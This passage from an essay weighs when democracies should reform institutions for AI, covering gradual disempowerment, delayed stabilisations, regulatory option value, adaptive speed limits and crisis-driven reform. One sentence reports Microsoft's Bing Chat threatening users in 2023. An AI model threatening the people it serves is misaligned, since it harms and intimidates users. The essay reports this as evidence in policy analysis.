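Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that AI could take away this leverage without anyone planning it. States have depended on citizens to staff the administration, pay taxes and serve in the army, which has given governments a reason to educate people and listen to them. Pay for work has made up about 60% of US GDP for more than a century. If AI did most of the work, governments would draw more of their revenue from AI profits and depend less on their citizens' prosperity. Oil-funded governments give some idea of the result,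 since rulers who do not need to tax people can more easily ignore them.

The same change could affect the use of force. Soldiers and police officers can refuse an order to fire on a crowd, and a government that mistreats their families risks losing their loyalty. Kulveit and colleagues expect automated forces to weaken both restraints, and AI surveillance to let governments stop protests before they grow. Elections could continue and every citizen would still have a vote, but a strike by workers whom AI had already replaced would not interrupt any work.

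Von Knebel (2026), in *Tearing at the Seams?*, doubts that fear of revolt was the main cause of democracy, partly because countries with heavily armed populations are not noticeably more democratic. But gun ownership is a poor measure of the danger of mass unrest, so this is weak evidence against Acemoglu and Robinson. Von Knebel gives more weight to the need for large armies, tax revenue and educated workers, and points out that European countries passed most of their universal suffrage laws around major wars. The disagreement hardly matters for AI, because automation could reduce all of these needs.

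Oil states are a weaker guide. Norway was an established democracy when it found oil in 1969, and it has remained one. This is encouraging for people who want strong institutions in place before the money arrives. But most Norwegian adults still work and pay taxes, so Norway's history doesn't show what happens when a state no longer needs them to. *Gradual Disempowerment* and similar accounts also assume that AI progress continues without interruption, as *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, points out. If progress stalled while employers still needed most workers, citizens would keep much of their leverage.

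Citizens of existing democracies can already vote, a protection that nineteenth-century workers lacked. Acemoglu and Robinson assume that nobody can withdraw the vote after granting it, since people are hard to exclude once they have organised parties. But automated administration and policing might make excluding them easier. Von Knebel also cites research finding that only about a fifth of democracies that begin to turn autocratic avoid breakdown.

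### Waiting for someone else to pay

Even when everyone agrees that a reform is necessary, they may disagree about how to divide the burden. In *Why Are Stabilizations Delayed?*, Alesina and Drazen (1991) studied governments that let deficits and inflation grow although everyone knew that taxes would have to rise. They describe the delay as a war of attrition, in which each group hopes that another will give in and accept the larger share of the tax increase.

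Suppose closing a deficit takes 100 a year in taxes, and the group that gives in will pay 70 while its rival pays 30. A group that outlasts its rival therefore saves 40 a year, which is worth 800 today at an interest rate of 5%. If another month of inflation costs the group 8 more than giving in now, it will hold out as long as it thinks there is more than a 1% chance that its rival will give in that month. With a 60–40 split, the saving is worth only 400, so the group needs a chance above 2%. With an equal split, neither group saves anything by outlasting the other, so they settle at once.

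The standoff lasts because neither side knows how much pain the other can bear. As months pass without a concession, each learns that its rival can hold out longer than it had hoped, until the group that suffers most from the delay gives in. That group may accept terms it had rejected earlier. Alesina and Drazen note that France's successful 1926 stabilisation programme was much like one that had failed in 1924, and that Israel's successful 1985 programme contained many measures the government had previously rejected.

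They argue that any policy with large winners and losers can produce such a standoff, and a tax system weakened by AI seems likely to cause one. Workers, pensioners, employers and AI companies might all agree that the state needs new revenue and still spend years trying to make one another pay. Emergency relief could prolong the dispute, because in the model groups hold out longer when arrangements such as linking wages to inflation soften the damage. That is not a good reason to leave people without help.

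The theory does not clearly support early action. Before the revenue falls, waiting does little harm to any group, so none has a reason to give in. An early deal would probably have to divide the burden roughly evenly, or be made before groups could tell which of them would pay more.

A shift in power can also shorten the argument over reform. Standoffs over deficits often ended when one side became dominant and made the weaker side pay, as happened to the working class in France and Italy in the 1920s. Alesina, Ardagna and Trebbi (2006) tested this theory on a large sample of countries in *Who Adjusts and When?* and found that governments were more likely to stabilise their finances when one party controlled both the executive and the legislature with a large majority, and when the executive faced fewer constraints. The study covers budgets and inflation, not constitutions, but it suggests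 that an AI industry with enough political influence could settle a tax dispute quickly and legally by making everyone else pay. Such a reform would be orderly at first, though the people who had to pay might later resist it.

### If AI strengthens citizens instead

AI might shift power towards ordinary people, contrary to what the argument so far assumes. The economist Lionel Page argues in *AI and democracy: friend or foe?* (2026) that citizens could use AI to check politicians' claims against the evidence and their earlier statements, which now takes time and expertise. In Brazil, activists launched a project in 2016 whose software, Rosie, looks for suspicious expense claims by members of parliament and publishes what it finds. If such tools spread, citizens would have more bargaining power in a few years than they do today, so delaying reform would favour them.

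There is little evidence so far of a large shift. Page cites an experiment with about 3,000 people in which those who used AI to research political questions became better at telling true information from false. They improved about as much as people who used ordinary internet searches, which the public has had for decades. Being well informed also doesn't make citizens needed. A citizen who can prove that a minister lied still depends on voters, courts or protesters to act on it.

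Page takes the opposite possibility just as seriously. Near the end of East Germany's existence, the Stasi, its secret police, had about 90,000 employees and 190,000 informants, or roughly one for every 60 of the country's 16 million or so people. A government could use AI to watch every citizen for a fraction of the cost. Page writes that AI will favour citizens only if people have systems that serve their own interests and AI companies have little central influence over the information those systems give them. A government that waited would be relying on competition between companies to create these conditions.

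### Who writes the early rules, and who enforces them?

Acting early does not guarantee fair rules. On Econlib (2010), the economist Bryan Caplan disputed Buchanan's view of real constitutions. He accepted that a veil may cover some constitutional rules but argued that most permanently lock in advantages someone already has. Vermeule recalls, for example, that some delegates to the American Constitutional Convention urged impartiality because nobody could know which class or region their descendants would belong to. Delegates from small states nevertheless held out for equal representation in the Senate, which still benefits those states.

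Today's leading AI companies could do the same. They have money, and legislators depend on them for information. Kulveit and colleagues warn that companies can turn economic power into favourable policy, which then brings them more economic power. An early law could therefore protect the companies that helped write it, especially if it imposed costs that only large firms could afford.

Legislators can sometimes create a veil of ignorance on purpose, by making it uncertain whom a rule will benefit. The Twenty-seventh Amendment delays any change in congressional pay until after the next House election, so members who vote for a rise cannot be sure of receiving it. A law giving the executive new powers over AI could likewise take effect only after the next election, when either party might hold office. Early action is therefore less urgent for some limits on government, because lawmakers can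 create this uncertainty as long as elections remain competitive. Delaying a law in this way helps much less with limits on private power, because an election does not change which company owns the best models. Vermeule adds that such rules deprive decision-makers of useful information and can remove the self-interest that motivates officials to act.

An early agreement must also be enforceable after power has shifted. No court could compel the United States or China to share superintelligence. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that advanced AI might eventually make enforcement possible, for example through automated armies that verifiably obey a treaty. They also note that such commitments could last indefinitely, even if both sides came to regret them.

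Within a country, enforcing an agreement depends on officials who obey the courts and refuse unlawful orders, and automation could replace many of them. The history of voting rights suggests that an agreement lasts longer when it gives the weaker side power of its own instead of a promise. Some of MacAskill and Moorhouse's proposals would do this, such as spreading data centres and the chip supply chain across democratic countries and ensuring that many parties keep access to the most advanced AI. A new oversight agency offers less protection, because a later government could underfund it or use it against opponents.

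## When is it better to wait?

A government that sets up an oversight agency today cannot know what AI will be able to do once the agency is working. People who favour waiting think acting without this knowledge is more dangerous than acting late. They argue that an early mistake can last for decades, while a delay of a year or two usually leaves time to act.

### Rules that outlast the technology

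*How Not to Embarrass the Future* (Dickinson and Frazier, 2025) argues that lawmakers facing a new technology are far more likely to err by rushing than by waiting too long. The main reason it gives is that statutes are "sticky". Once a law is in force, companies adapt to it, and some people come to earn their living from compliance, which gives them a reason to defend the law even if it works badly.

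Laws that are hard to change can also spread. California once set a flammability standard for furniture that became, in effect, the national standard, and it led to flame-retardant chemicals in homes across the country. People understood the harm to health only later. Dickinson and Frazier fear that one large state, or the European Union, could set AI rules for everyone in the same way.

The Audio Home Recording Act of 1992 is an example of a detailed rule that soon became outdated. Digital audio tape let people copy music without loss of quality, and the American music industry wanted protection. Congress required manufacturers of digital audio recorders to install a system that blocked copies of copies, and to pay royalties on recorders and blank media. In return, consumers gained protection from lawsuits over copying music at home. By the end of the decade people were copying music on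 personal computers, which the Act did not cover. In 1999 a federal appeals court ruled that the Act did not cover the Rio, an early portable MP3 player, either, because it took its music from a computer's hard drive.

The Act did little to hold back the MP3 player, because its definitions were too narrow to cover it. The case is therefore better evidence that detailed rules become useless than that they block progress. Waiting would also have had a drawback in 1992, because the threat of lawsuits had helped keep digital tape recorders out of American shops.

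Rules that depend on computing power have become outdated even faster. SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, and New York's RAISE Act tied some duties to the amount of computing power a developer used to train a model. Dickinson and Frazier object that ordinary models will soon pass thresholds meant for the largest few. Leicht's *A Moving Target* describes the opposite error, in which a training threshold misses models that gain their ability from longer computing after training. The shift towards computing after training also troubled the drafters of the EU's AI Act.

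Leicht has the same doubt about comprehensive AI regulation as he does about laws on superintelligence. It is not clear whether the rules should apply to models, complete systems or the companies that build them. But he opposed a ban on state AI laws because governments might suddenly need to act, and he supports early work on transparency and state capacity.

Dickinson and Frazier would rely first on the common law, which judges develop case by case. If a chatbot produces a false and damaging statement about someone, defamation law already has a test for whether the company is at fault. If an autonomous machine injures someone, a court can ask whether the design was defective or the operator careless. Judges don't have to decide now how to treat uses of AI that may appear in five years, and lawsuits bring out facts about failures that legislators could not have predicted. Dickinson and Frazier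 accept that courts are slow and sometimes inconsistent, and would allow narrow, temporary statutes where the common law leaves a gap.

Courts work best when an identifiable person has suffered harm and can prove who caused it. They can compensate a worker injured by a robot, but they cannot design a new tax base or decide how many signatures a ballot initiative should need. Some, like the German social courts, are also struggling with AI-written claims. The argument for relying on courts is therefore much stronger for regulating AI products than for reforming democratic institutions.

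### Would there be time to act later?

Dean Ball, who writes the newsletter Hyperdimensional, made a more specific case for waiting in 2024, while California was considering SB 1047. In *The Timing of AI Regulation*, Ball argues that anyone who thinks it will be too late to act once the danger is clear must believe all of the following:

1. AI models will go from causing little harm to enabling catastrophes, such as $500 million of damage, in a single leap.
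2. Those models will be out of control, because a developer releases them openly or guards them badly, or because a malicious group builds its own.
3. Policymakers will remain indifferent while this happens, probably over 6 to 18 months.

Ball finds a sudden leap believable but thinks it very unlikely that all three beliefs are true. If each had an even chance of being true and they were independent, the chance of all three being true would be one in eight. But they are not independent, because a sudden leap would give governments less time to notice the danger and so make a late response more likely.

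Ball argues that governments would not be indifferent, pointing to how quickly the US government took control of daily life during the pandemic. It could also seize an AI laboratory's computers and intellectual property under the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives the president powers over industry. This is a good reason to expect a response, but not an orderly one, since such a seizure is the kind of abrupt step that advocates of early reform want to avoid.

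Events since 2024 partly support Ball. In *Technology Speed Limits*, published in June 2026, the economists Koh and Sanguanmoo wrote that a well-known 2023 call to pause large AI experiments looked premature in hindsight, because more powerful systems had not caused significant harm. But Bengio and colleagues had reported that February that criminals and state-linked attackers were already using AI. Governments have paid attention to AI but disagreed about what to do. In July 2025 the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. President Trump later issued an executive order intended to override state AI laws (Mayer-Schönberger and Gasser 2026, *How to Regulate, or Not Regulate, AI*).

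Ball's argument is about catastrophic misuse and does not easily apply to slower problems. Ball accepts that the US government has handled slow crises badly, including the federal debt. A gradual loss of income-tax revenue would probably be another slow crisis.

### The value of keeping a choice open

In *The Value of Waiting*, Rinehart (2025) takes an argument for delay from finance. A company has a "real option" when it has the right, but not the obligation, to invest later. A regulator that has not yet acted is in a similar position. Acting now gives up some of its freedom to choose later, so the benefits of a new rule must exceed both the rule's costs and the option value of waiting, which is what the regulator would gain by keeping the choice open until it knows more.

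Rinehart adds that waiting does not leave AI unregulated. US agencies already have powers over consumer protection and product recalls, and more than 500 federal regulations, standards and other documents are relevant to AI. But he acknowledges that waiting leaves companies unsure of their future obligations, which is one reason large technology firms often ask for federal rules.

The following example, with invented numbers, shows when the option is worth keeping. A government must choose between two designs for a reform and thinks each is equally likely to be the right one. The right design is worth 10 and the wrong one −6, so acting now on a guess is worth

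½ × 10 + ½ × (−6) = 2.

If the government waits, it will find out which design is right. The delay does damage worth 3, so the reform is then worth only 7. There is also a probability *p* that the chance to reform disappears during the wait, perhaps because a powerful new interest can block it. The result in that case is −8. Waiting is therefore worth

7 × (1 − *p*) − 8 × *p* = 7 − 15*p*,

which is more than 2 only if *p* is below one third.

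The government could also leave the choice of design open but spend 1 now on capacity, such as staff, data and standby powers. Suppose this cuts the chance of losing the opportunity to a quarter of *p*. Building capacity is then worth

7 − 15*p*/4 − 1 = 6 − 3.75*p*.

This is better than simply waiting once *p* exceeds about 0.09, and better than acting on a guess whatever *p* is.

| Chance of losing the opportunity (*p*) | Act now on a guess | Wait | Build capacity, then choose |
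|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 7 | 6 |
| 0.05 | 2 | 6.25 | 5.8 |
| 0.2 | 2 | 4 | 5.25 |
| 0.5 | 2 | −0.5 | 4.1 |
| 0.8 | 2 | −5 | 3 |

If *p* were one in eight, as in the illustration of Ball's argument, waiting would be better than guessing, but building capacity would be better still.

The answer also depends on how easily the government can correct a mistake. Suppose it could repair the wrong design later, making that choice worth 0 instead of −6. Acting now would be worth 5, and waiting would be better only if *p* were below about 0.13. If the wrong design did lasting damage worth −12, acting now would be worth −1, and waiting would be better if *p* were below 0.53. Much of the dispute about timing is about the size of *p* and how easily mistakes can be corrected. Advocates of early action tend to think *p* is high, while people who favour waiting tend to think mistakes are close to permanent.

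Mayer-Schönberger and Gasser reject the assumption that a government has only one chance to regulate AI, because people can change rules once they know more. They compare AI with the early days of steam trains, when the authorities worried that passengers would suffocate at high speed and neglected the danger of exploding boilers. But they acknowledge that agreement on rules is hard to reach, so rules are more likely to persist than to change.

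An agency can reverse a new procedure in weeks, so it has little to gain from waiting. The timing of a constitutional amendment is harder to judge. An amendment is difficult to undo, which is a reason to wait, but a group that gains power from AI in the meantime could block it. A government would have to compare these two risks, and nobody has good figures for either.

The case for building capacity also depends on how much protection it provides. If it only halved *p* in the example, acting on a guess would be better once *p* passed about 0.53. Tewari (2026), a venture investor, derives a similar condition for companies adopting AI in *Pilot Early, Commit Late*: a small pilot is better than waiting exactly when the skills it builds are worth more than the pilot costs. Tewari also finds that faster progress can be a reason to postpone a full commitment if a system installed today would benefit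 little from later improvements. A law written around today's models may also adapt poorly to later ones. But a company that waits can usually still buy AI next year, whereas a government that waits may lose the votes it needs to act.

### Slowing the technology while society learns

Economists have also studied delaying the use of a technology instead of delaying the law. *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) models an economy in which every sector starts with an old technology and can switch to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may cause a disaster, such as mass unemployment or disinformation that harms democracy. If it does, some sectors that have switched will be unable to switch back.

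Nobody knows at first whether there will be a disaster, but each year without one makes it less likely. If the initial probability is *m* and a disaster, where there is one, arrives at a rate of λ per year, then the probability after *t* quiet years is

*m*e^(−λ*t*) ÷ (*m*e^(−λ*t*) + 1 − *m*).

Acemoglu and Lensman's numerical example starts with a 20% probability that the new technology can cause a disaster, and assumes that such a disaster would take 20 years to arrive on average. The probability falls to about 8% after 20 years without a disaster and about 3% after 40. A sector should switch once its gain from the new technology exceeds the expected loss from being stuck with it after a disaster. Sectors that could do little damage therefore switch earlier than dangerous ones.

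In this example, the economy takes about 40 years to adopt the new technology fully if that technology grows 0.6 percentage points a year faster than the old one. If it grows 1.8 points faster, full adoption takes almost 60 years. Faster progress leads to slower adoption because the damage from misuse grows with the technology's abilities. A short delay also gives up little compared with benefits that will keep growing for a long time. When possible damages are small, faster progress is instead a reason to adopt sooner.

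The model offers only weak support for leaving AI alone. In it, companies adopt the technology too quickly because they bear only part of the damage, so the government has to slow them down with taxes or by keeping the technology out of the most dangerous sectors until it looks safe. People who want to postpone legislation cannot rely on this result without explaining who will slow adoption in the meantime.

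Acemoglu and Lensman also assume that society learns at the same rate however much it uses the technology. In *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, Gans assumes instead that society learns from real-world use, and finds that faster adoption is then generally better because it reveals harms sooner and people can react to them.

Koh and Sanguanmoo put both kinds of learning into one model. In each period, a company decides how far to expand a technology, and it cannot reverse the expansion later. The company learns by doing, because wider use reveals effects, and by waiting, because some effects take time to appear. Learning by doing risks spreading something dangerous, while learning by waiting postpones the benefits. The regulator knows no more than the company, and often less.

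One proposal is an adaptive speed limit, which caps how far a company may expand in each period and changes as the regulator learns. The regulator sets the limit at the path it would choose if it controlled the technology itself. The company may expand more slowly than the limit at no charge. Because the company is more willing than society to take risks, it will hold back only when it has seen something that worries it or wants to see more first, and society gains from its restraint in either case.

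They prove that this limit gives the best possible worst-case guarantee, whatever the company learns and however strongly it favours risk. They also prove that, when the technology has a finite number of possible levels, any other policy with the same guarantee would give the regulator a reason to abandon it later. This matters in politics because a policy that a future government will want to drop is not very credible.

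The theorems assume that the company is the less cautious party, that expansion is irreversible, and that the regulator wants what is best for society, can measure the technology's level and can enforce the cap. A policy with the best worst case may do worse than others on average. Koh and Sanguanmoo leave open where the limits should be, who should set them and how to monitor them, and they think AI may still be some distance from needing any such policy.

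Their model can also include the time that people need to build protective institutions. Slower expansion then has the further benefit that rules and safety measures can catch up before the technology is everywhere. In an earlier model, Koh and Sanguanmoo (*Robust Technology Regulation*, 2024) found that a fixed cap works best when the regulator's beliefs never change, and a moving cap works best when the regulator also learns. They conclude that expertise matters in regulation. A government that wants to use a moving cap later will therefore need people who can understand the evidence as it comes in.

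### When the evidence does not arrive by itself

The option to wait is valuable only if the government can learn something by waiting. In the invented example, a government that learned nothing during the delay would still have to guess. The guess would be worth 2 and the delay would lose 3, so waiting would be worth −1 even if there were no chance of losing the opportunity.

*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) argues that demanding strong evidence before any regulation can prevent that evidence from appearing. Companies hold much of it and choose what to publish. When Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened some users in 2023, the company fixed the problem but never published a report on what had caused it. Researchers also study easily measured harms more than harms that build up slowly across a society.

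A period without disasters can mislead people too. The space shuttle Challenger flew nine successful missions before it exploded in 1986, and those successes helped engineers discount warnings. This is a reason to be cautious about Koh and Sanguanmoo's remark that powerful AI systems have so far done no significant harm.

Industries have used demands for more evidence to delay regulation. In 1965 a cancer doctor told Congress to take no action on tobacco without "reasonably positive evidence", and opponents of climate policy later made similar arguments. Casper and colleagues warn against assuming that everyone who asks for more evidence about AI is acting in bad faith. Still, given this history, a legislature waiting for evidence should ask whether anyone is collecting it.

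Casper and colleagues separate substantive rules from process rules, which govern only how developers work. Ignorance can be a good reason to postpone a substantive rule, but it is a reason to adopt process rules now, because many of them produce information. They list 15 such measures, including a public register of advanced models, reports of serious incidents and protection for whistleblowers. By their count in February 2025, the European Union had fully adopted nine of these, and the United States and Britain one each.

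Casper and colleagues also use this distinction to offer a limited defence of computing thresholds. A badly set threshold can do real harm if it decides which models a company may release. If it decides only which companies must register, it creates unnecessary paperwork for some of them, which Casper and colleagues consider practically negligible. That judgement is too confident, because other process requirements have been expensive. Dickinson and Frazier report that one environmental impact statement, which US agencies prepare as a process requirement, may cost between $250,000 and $2 million, with little information on whether the benefits justify it. A register would probably cost far less, but it could still grow, and it would provide no information about dangerous models that the threshold missed.

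The benefit of waiting also depends on how well people use the extra time. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, models an AI laboratory that must keep the monthly risk of catastrophe below a ceiling without falling too far behind a rival. Safety research has to cut the danger of the final model by a factor of about 57. In Gan's scenario this takes at least 17.2 months, even if the laboratory uses all its computing power for safety. The laboratory has 30 months, with 18 for development at full speed and 12 of permitted delay. If safety research were less than 57% as productive as the scenario assumes, the laboratory could not meet both requirements. Gan relies on other forecasters' judgements for these figures because nobody has measured how productive safety research is.

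Some people argue for early preparation because they think being unprepared does far more harm than preparing too soon. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) accept only part of this argument in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, written for the US research organisation RAND. If very capable AI arrives in the early 2030s, an unprepared government could face dangerous systems without safeguards. If it does not arrive until 2050, early spending on expertise and testing will still have been useful. But premature rules can favour large companies over new ones and discourage research, and nobody can count the inventions lost as a result. The argument for early preparation could also justify almost any precaution if taken far enough.

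Sarma and colleagues would start with investments that are useful on any timeline, such as technical staff and the ability to test AI systems. They think security policy should assume that dangerous AI will come early, because being caught without safeguards would do much more harm than building testing capacity too soon. Policies on jobs can wait for measurable effects on employment and wages, but governments must still prepare for them in advance, since better unemployment insurance and retraining programmes take years to legislate and set up. The flat $600 payments of 2020 were a result of lacking such preparation.

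### Who inherits the new capacity?

The advice to build capacity early assumes that later governments will use it well. *AI Governance under Political Turnover* (Peterson, 2026) shows how reforms made in good faith could help an autocrat. The model concerns AI that officials use in public administration, for example to assess cases and draft decisions. Because AI can make errors that are hard to explain, agencies surround it with standard tests, records and approval criteria. These make open abuse easier to detect, but officials can also learn which actions pass review and which raise an alarm, because the boundary between them is stable.

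Suppose a new president wants to use a regulatory agency against political opponents. Without AI, the president would have to persuade many officials to interpret the rules selectively, and any of them could refuse or talk to a journalist. If the agency relies on AI for review, a few loyal officials could revise a decision and resubmit it until the AI approved it, then use the same reasoning in thousands of other cases. Each step would look lawful, but together the steps could weaken the limits on the president's power.

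An autocrat in the model can therefore succeed through open abuse or through quiet abuse that passes review. Standardising procedures makes open abuse less likely to succeed and quiet abuse more likely to succeed. The table uses invented numbers to show how the balance can change. The last two columns give the chance that at least one kind of abuse succeeds once an autocrat is in office.

| Standardisation | Open abuse succeeds | Quiet abuse succeeds, weak safeguards | Quiet abuse succeeds, strong safeguards | Either succeeds, weak safeguards | Either succeeds, strong safeguards |
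|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 10% | 10% | 55% | 55% |
| Partial | 20% | 30% | 15% | 44% | 32% |
| Full | 10% | 50% | 20% | 55% | 28% |

When safeguards are weak, some standardisation protects democracy but further standardisation undoes the gain, whereas with strong safeguards further standardisation continues to help. Peterson's safeguards include limiting how many versions officials can submit, separating the people who review decisions from those who carry them out, and having courts or appeal bodies that can quickly reverse abuses. Records that outsiders can inspect protect democracy in both cases, while the danger comes from approval criteria that insiders can learn and reuse.

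The replies from Casper and colleagues and from RAND do not answer this objection, because it applies to the capacity they want governments to build whatever happens. In the earlier example, with *p* at 0.2, building capacity was better than waiting by 1.25. If the new capacity would add 10 to the damage an autocrat could do, a 12.5% chance of an autocratic successor would cancel that advantage.

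Peterson's model is theoretical and includes no data, so it cannot be used to estimate how large the danger is. Clearer rules might also leave fewer ambiguous cases to exploit, which could weaken or remove the effect. The model applies less to teams that only test companies' AI systems or collect information about them, because these teams do not make decisions about citizens.

Waiting is not a reliable defence either. In Peterson's model, pressure to cut costs or speed up services leads governments to automate more, and a government that has not strengthened its safeguards by then can enter the dangerous range without intending to. Later democratic governments may repair only part of the system, because agencies have come to depend on it. Independent reviewers and fast appeals take longer to set up than the automation they are meant to control, so a government that expects to automate its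 agencies has reason to start on these safeguards first.

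## Why do democracies often reform only after a crisis, and does the reform suffer for it?

Governments often know for years that they need better safeguards and still don't build them. Independent reviewers, trained staff and tested procedures cost money immediately, and if they work, voters may never notice. Political scientists have measured this problem in American spending on natural disasters, which has unusually good records.

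### Votes for relief but not for preparedness

Healy and Malhotra (2009), in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, compared federal disaster spending with the presidential vote in almost every US county at the five elections from 1988 to 2004. They divided the spending into relief, such as payments to farmers who had lost crops, and preparedness, such as flood defences and earthquake planning. They looked at changes within each county and removed effects common to the whole country in a given year, so that a county's usual loyalties or a national boom could not distort the result. They also accounted for the damage from disasters.

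Relief won votes. In percentage points, the president's party gained about

0.454 × the change in ln(relief per person + 1).

Raising relief in a county from $1 to $10 a person therefore raised the party's vote share by about 0.77 points, and the party gained roughly one vote for every $27,000. Preparedness spending had no detectable effect on the vote.

Yet Healy and Malhotra estimate that each extra dollar spent on preparedness cut disaster damage by $7.37 in a single four-year election cycle. They assume that the protection weakens by 6% a year and discount later savings by 4% a year. On those assumptions, the dollar saves about $5.00 in the second cycle, $3.40 in the third and $2.30 in the fourth, and about $15 in total over all the cycles after the first. From 1985 to 2004 the federal government nevertheless spent an average of $3.05 billion a year on relief and only $195 million on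 preparedness.

The $15 is an average over projects that officials had already chosen, which were probably among the best available, so the next dollar would have saved less. The estimate also has a wide margin of error, from $1.60 to $13 for the saving in one cycle.

Voters ignored preparedness projects even when they began and ended within a single presidential term, so the delay in benefits can't fully explain their indifference. Who received the money mattered more. Spending won votes only when it was paid directly to individuals, and not when it went to relief for whole communities, such as clearing debris. A laboratory for testing AI systems or a faster appeals court would also benefit people collectively, so politicians can expect little reward for creating either, and more for sending cheques to workers who have lost their jobs.

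Other research is more encouraging. The 2035 Initiative's *Voters care about disaster preparedness just as much as relief* summarises a 2022 paper by Anderson, DeLeo and Taylor, which found that legislators underestimate public support for preparedness. Both findings could be right. People may favour flood defences without knowing that the president paid for the ones near them. If so, politicians could win votes by telling them.

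### When governments do pay early

Some governments do accept losses now for benefits much later. Jacobs (2011), in *Governing for the Long Term*, identifies three hurdles to such policies. Voters have little attention, so a politician who imposes visible losses risks being voted out. The long-term effects are complex, so nobody can be sure the benefits will arrive. The government also needs the institutional capacity to get the policy adopted.

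The New Zealand policy scholar Jonathan Boston argues that long-term investment is most likely when politicians feel fairly safe from defeat, when political leaders agree that the policy will work and that later governments will find it hard to misuse, and when organised groups think the policy compares well with their alternatives.

Canada met these conditions in the 1990s. In 1995 the chief actuary, who checks the national pension plan's finances, projected that the plan's fund would run out by 2015. Two years later, before any pensioner had missed a payment, the federal government and most provinces agreed to raise contributions from about 6% of covered earnings to 9.9% by 2003 and to invest the surplus. Because the plan's rules required broad provincial consent, governments of different parties shared the blame for the higher contributions.

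Prediction would be the hardest part of making AI policy. An actuary can forecast pension costs decades ahead because most future pensioners are already alive, but experts disagree about what AI will do to jobs within five years. A government can make prediction a little easier by giving a trusted official the data and the duty to publish regular forecasts, as Canada did. Institutions can strengthen or weaken the tendency to act late, and Jacobs (2016), in *Policy making for the long term in advanced democracies*, also stresses how much democratic governments differ in their willingness to invest for the long term.

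### Long quiet periods and short windows

In *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), the political scientist John Kingdon explained why reform often comes suddenly. He drew on 247 interviews with people who worked on health and transport policy in Washington, and found that problems, proposals and political moods develop largely separately. A "policy window" opens when a disaster makes a problem urgent or an election changes who is in charge. Someone who already has a proposal then presents it as the answer. The window soon closes, because attention moves elsewhere or the government has done something that looks like enough. There is rarely time to write a good proposal from scratch, so the ones that succeed have usually been in circulation for years.

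A crisis gives anyone with a draft reform a chance to get it adopted, even if the draft is poor. President Bush signed the USA PATRIOT Act, which contained surveillance powers the Justice Department had wanted for years, 45 days after the attacks of 11 September 2001. After an AI disaster, the companies that build the technology would be among the few organisations with detailed proposals ready. Public bodies therefore have a reason to prepare their own drafts, even if they hope never to use them.

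In *Agendas and Instability in American Politics* (1993), Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones argue that Congress can attend to only a few subjects at once and leaves the rest to small groups of specialists, who mostly share a favourable view of the policy they run. Changes therefore stay small between windows for reform. When outsiders begin to see the subject differently and take it to other committees, the courts or state governments, policy can change very quickly. They call this pattern "punctuated equilibrium", a term from evolutionary biology.

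Their best-known example is civilian nuclear power. A small circle of officials, legislators and companies promoted it through the 1950s and 1960s. Critics then took the dispute to courts and state regulators, and orders for new American reactors had collapsed before the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979. Reformers can therefore sometimes succeed without a disaster by moving an issue to people who haven't dealt with it before.

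Institutional drift continues between crises. The political scientist Jacob Hacker pointed out that opponents of a social programme can weaken it without the votes to repeal it, by blocking every attempt to update it as the world changes. The US federal minimum wage, for example, reached $7.25 an hour in July 2009 and was still $7.25 in 2025, by which time inflation had cut its buying power by about a third.

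American unemployment insurance could drift in a similar way. It normally pays only people who have worked recently, because it was designed for layoffs. If AI mainly leads employers to hire fewer people, as early figures on white-collar work suggest it might, many of those affected will be graduates who never got a first job and so cannot claim. A hiring slowdown involves no sudden event, such as a factory closure, to prompt reform, so a large backlog of needed changes can build up with no obvious time to start on them.

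### Does a crisis produce reform?

Many economists believe that things have to get worse before governments will fix them. This is hard to test, partly because governments seldom change policies that are working and very bad years tend to be followed by better ones whatever anyone does.

Easterly and Drazen (2001), in *Do Crises Induce Reform?*, tested whether crises lead to reform by comparing what happened after extreme and moderate crises. If troubles simply faded with time, countries that had suffered extreme inflation should still have done somewhat worse afterwards than countries that had suffered moderately high inflation. In fact they did better, as did countries with an extreme black-market premium (the gap between the official exchange rate and the street price of foreign currency). This suggests that severe crises pushed governments into reforms that milder trouble did not.

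But Easterly and Drazen found no similar evidence for high budget deficits, high current account deficits or shrinking economies. They suggest that the pattern of foreign aid may help explain the difference. The war of attrition, in which each group wants someone else to pay, offers another explanation. Extreme inflation hurts nearly everyone every day, while a government can cover a deficit by borrowing.

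AI could cause both kinds of trouble. A cyberattack that shut hospitals across a country would be as hard to ignore as extreme inflation. A slow loss of income-tax revenue would appear as a budget deficit, which did not reliably lead to reform in the study. A government that waits for a crisis may therefore take a long time to reform taxes. The study covers economic performance, not courts or constitutions, so it offers only suggestive evidence about institutional reform.

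*Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (2026), from the British research institute Chatham House, argues that countries may agree on serious international AI rules only after a crisis, when decisions have to come quickly and are harder to block. It draws on studies of the financial crisis of 2007–08, the WannaCry ransomware attacks of 2017 and the COVID-19 pandemic. It concludes that governments in a crisis mostly use existing arrangements, and that attempts to build expertise and monitoring from scratch afterwards are likely to fail.

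Chatham House also cites the Chernobyl disaster, which led to international rules on nuclear safety and openness. The reactor exploded on 26 April 1986. Five months later, members of the International Atomic Energy Agency adopted a convention that obliges countries to report accidents whose radiation could cross a border. Negotiators could move so fast because the agency had published voluntary guidelines on the subject the year before. The guidelines had attracted little interest until the accident.

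A handful of cases cannot show how often crises lead to good rules, and Chatham House itself treats the disjointed response to COVID-19 as a warning. But its evidence fits Kingdon's account and the experience of 2020, when governments did best with systems they already had.

### Constitutions written at the wrong time

Constitutions need more care than emergency laws because they are supposed to last. *Forces and Mechanisms in the Constitution-Making Process* (Elster, 1995) found that new constitutions in Europe and North America since the 1780s nearly always followed a revolution, a war, an economic crisis, the collapse of a regime or the birth of a state. Drafters should be calm and think of later generations, but countries usually ask for a new constitution when people are angry or afraid. In calm times, there may be too little pressure to finish one.

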